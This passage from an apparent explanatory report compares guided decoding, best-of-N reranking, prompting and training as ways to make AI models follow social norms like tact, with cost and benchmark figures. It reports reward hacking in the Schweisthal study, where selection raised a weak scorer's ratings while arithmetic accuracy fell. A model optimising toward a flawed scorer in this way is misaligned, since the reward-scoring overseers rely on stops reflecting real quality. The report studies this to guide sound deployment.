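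|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4.41 | 6.3 | 4.06 |
| Full guidance | 5.42 | 22.9 | 4.15 |
| FastGuide | 4.70 | 6.2 | 4.04 |

Across all the tests, full guidance raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points over best-of-4 but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. FastGuide saves time by computing the guidance once for up to eight tokens and reusing it. It still fills in those tokens one at a time and updates the model's own predictions after each, because guidance makes tokens chosen together more likely to clash. Reusing the guidance cut the running time to between 0.9 and 1.3 times that of best-of-4, but it also reduced the gain in reward to between 0.1 and 0.65 points.

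Even that gain may not mean better text, because the same reward model guided the writing and measured the reward. The judge, a language model that took no part in the guidance, rated FastGuide's texts between 0.02 points lower and 0.05 points higher than those from best-of-4. Full guidance did slightly better, with gains of 0.03 to 0.09 points. Best-of-N also used only four samples, although it could have drawn about 16 in the time full guidance took. The benchmarks covered areas such as coding, mathematics and safety, but not social norms.

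### How much room does a good first reply leave?

If 95% of a model's first replies are suitable, even perfect selection can improve at most the other 5%. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, found much the same in practice. Their system generates several candidates, rejects any that fail a strict check, and ranks the rest by a weighted combination of softer scores. In one test, models answered 50 questions from supplied documents, with eight candidates per question. The table shows the average combined score for correctness and avoiding unsupported claims.

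| Model | First answer | Selected answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.58 | 0.79 | +0.21 |
| Phi-4 | 0.735 | 0.713 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |

Selection helped greatly when a model's first answer was often wrong or malformed. For the other three models, the change was about one question in 50, which could be chance. Selection also can't help when the candidates are all the same. In a test on planning robot movements, Gemma 4 produced identical plans in 13 of 15 scenes.

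Most of the gains came from comparing candidates with strict checks, such as whether a program runs or a cited document exists. Candidates that passed had such similar softer scores that changing the weights on those scores rarely changed the choice. On competitive programming problems, choosing by the share of tests passed worked better than blending that share with other scores, including a language model's opinion of the code. This is discouraging for tact, because no strict check can establish that a comment on a wedding speech is tactful, and a reranker has to rely on softer scores.

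However, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found gains from best-of-N on open-ended tasks, using language models as judges. The chosen reply beat a single reply in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. Open-ended replies vary in quality by degrees, so choosing among them may help more than it does on tasks where most first answers are already right.

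### Choosing the number of candidates

Schweisthal and colleagues tested how many candidates to draw, using school arithmetic problems, three small models and two scorers. With the weaker scorer, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but accuracy peaked and then fell, which is an example of reward hacking. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, from a single answer to best-of-256.

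| Model | Weaker scorer | Better scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the weaker scorer, Qwen3.5 did best at N = 1, meaning no selection. Even the better scorer improved Qwen3.5 much less than the other two models.

An operator can estimate the right N from ratings of ordinary replies, but not from the scores alone. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one rated reply per prompt, plus a pool of unrated replies to show how highly the scorer ranks it. Best-of-N makes a reply that outscores a fraction $u$ of the pool about $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely, so they give its rating that weight. With N = 16, the weight is about 3.3 for a reply that outscores 90% of the pool and close to zero for one in the middle. They also use predicted ratings to make the estimate more stable.

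The estimate becomes unreliable for large N because very few rated replies rank high enough to matter. At N = 256, their 3,973 ratings carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, so they suggest a cautious rule that uses more than one candidate only when the data show an improvement with high confidence. For Qwen3.5 with the weaker scorer, picking the N with the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of trials, compared with 14% for the cautious rule.

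Neither this study nor Ramesh and Huang's tested social norms. Ratings of tact would have to come from people who know the situation, and raters would disagree about tact more than they do about arithmetic.

### Prompting, training and the remaining cases

Today's assistants follow social norms mainly because of their training and the instructions in their prompts, both of which cost little per reply. At GPT-6.1 Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens, a 50-token instruction about tact costs a hundredth of a cent, while 15 extra replies of 200 tokens cost 3 cents. A prompt can also improve the candidate replies. In Winiarek and colleagues' group chats, a hint that a norm might apply improved the candidates from two of the models.

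Developers can also combine training with selection. Mudgal and colleagues first trained a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then added blockwise selection. With 8 candidates per block, the trained model did about as well as the model without this training did with 32. Customers can't fine-tune, or further train, every model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

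An operator should therefore write a good prompt first and count how often it fails. If people who know the norm read 50 replies to typical requests and find none unsuitable, the true failure rate is probably below 6%. Best-of-16 would then generate 16 candidates instead of one for every request, to fix at most about 6% of replies.

If the selected reply still has faults, revising it may take less computation than sampling more candidates. In Ramesh and Huang's programming test, selection raised one model's combined score for correct and secure code from 0.63 to 0.75. Telling the model which checks had failed, and keeping its revision only if it scored higher, raised the score to 0.85. A chatbot could get similar feedback, such as "the reply never mentions the speech's length", if the scorer can identify the fault.

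Logit manipulation is most useful to operators who run their own open-weight model, need to stream replies, and want to enforce a norm that shows in particular words, such as formal address or simple vocabulary. It can also help a small model that follows instructions poorly. With a large hosted model, an instruction in the prompt is easier to write and lets the model adapt to the situation.

Reranking makes most sense when bad replies are rare but harmful, the reply isn't needed immediately, and the scorer's ratings match those of people who know the norm. For example, a company might use it to write rejection letters to job applicants overnight. OpenAI charges 40% less on some models for work it can take up to eight hours to finish, so sixteen drafts would cost about as much as ten at the normal rate.

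For live chat, the operator can check the first reply and sample another only if it fails. If 90% of replies pass, the operator generates an average of 1.1 replies instead of 16, though the user must still wait for a complete reply before seeing any of it.
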